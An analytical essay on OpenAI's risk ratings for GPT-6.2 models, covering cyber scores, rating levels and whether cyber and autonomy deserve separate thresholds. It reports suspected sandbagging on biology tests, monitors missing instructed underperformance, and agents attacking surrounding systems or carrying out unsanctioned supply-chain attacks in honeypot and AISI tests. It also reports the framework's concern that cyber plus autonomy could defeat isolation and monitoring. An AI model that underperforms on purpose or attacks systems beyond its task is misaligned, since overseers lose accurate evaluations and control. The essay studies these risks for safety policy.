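Three of the four models have the same cyber rating but differ in capability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports how often each ran its own code on OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws. GPT-6 Astra did so in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter November model, was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had been the first to reach Critical in September. No model solved any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges or successfully attacked a fully protected target.

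Critical is the highest level, so the rating can't record progress beyond it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests perhaps adding a higher level. The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these helped people compare models, even though they didn't restrict anything. A public scale with more levels would be useful, but each level's requirements matter most for the decision to release a model. A "super-Critical" rating with no new safeguards would describe a model's capabilities without changing the conditions for its release.

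#### Could the biology ratings be too low?

GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level biology tests and only a little better on the Critical ones. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both improvements and declines, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or not.

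Some circumstantial evidence supports this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. When OpenAI told the earlier Astra to underperform, its monitors sometimes missed the underperformance. But a model that can hide underperformance when told to hasn't necessarily done so unprompted. More frequent refusals, small question sets and real differences between the tests could also explain mixed results like these. Under its framework, OpenAI should use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability if it can't get around the underperformance. If it did that here, the estimate would depend heavily on how much weight it gave to Sequitur's result.

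### Should cyber and autonomy have separate ratings?

The ratings are some of the best evidence for rating the domains separately. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra scored within three percentage points of each other on recent browser flaws, yet only Astra reached High in self-improvement. The difference in self-improvement could be smaller than the ratings imply, since two similar models can fall on either side of a threshold, but thezvi notes that several other tests found substantial differences between the two. A combined score would hide these differences and could lead a company to restrict the wrong things. For example, a filter that blocks requests for attack code would not stop a research agent from altering experimental results.

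The High threshold also concerns different people: novices who want to cause harm in biology, and OpenAI's own researchers, with no such intent, in self-improvement. OpenAI could respond to Astra's cyber rating partly by limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers. Limiting access wouldn't address the self-improvement risk, because the approved users would be the ones creating it.

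Tests of cyber and autonomy measure many of the same skills, and AISI estimates that the two are growing at similar rates. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework also overlap. Critical in cyber already requires the model to act without a person, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyber attack. According to the framework, a model with both abilities could get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, which would undermine its protection against every other risk. The biology row includes no ability that would weaken the other protections in this way.

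A simple calculation shows how a cyber improvement can raise the risk from autonomy. Suppose a company runs an agent n times, the agent attempts an unauthorised attack in a share q of those runs, and a share c of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$E = n \times q \times c$$

If a company runs an agent 100,000 times and the agent attempts an attack in one of every 10,000 runs, there will be ten attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, the company should expect an average of 0.5 successful attacks. If 50% succeed, it should expect five. That is ten times as many successful attacks, even though the model is no more inclined to misbehave and its autonomy scores might not have changed.

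The value of q is very uncertain, as the conflicting evidence on Astra shows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a "honeypot" test from the hardest tasks in the benchmark its agents had been working on. The test let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in AISI's simulations, also from September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

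Both results can be right because the tests covered different opportunities for misconduct. OpenAI designed its honeypot around a failure it already knew about, and later added a note to the system card on how the test relates to Astra's training. A model may have learned to leave a benchmark's infrastructure alone without learning to do the same with suppliers' software. AISI's result therefore deserves more weight as a guide to situations OpenAI hadn't anticipated. It is also a reason not to conclude from zero attempts in one kind of test that a model has no propensity for misconduct in general.

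AISI's simulations, like the real incidents of 2026, fall under both cyber attack and autonomy. If separate teams rated the two domains, each could reasonably conclude that the other was responsible for such cases. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with Astra by planning from the start for cyber harm caused either by a malicious user or by the model acting without permission.

On balance, companies should keep separate thresholds for each ability, because scores do differ between domains and a company needs to know which one has changed. Safeguards against the model itself should depend on a combination of abilities. A High rating in any domain, together with evidence that the model can work for long periods without direction, would be a better trigger for them than a cyber rating alone. OpenAI was already close to this in practice in November, since it monitored all internal deployments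 that use tools, but its published framework still requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement.
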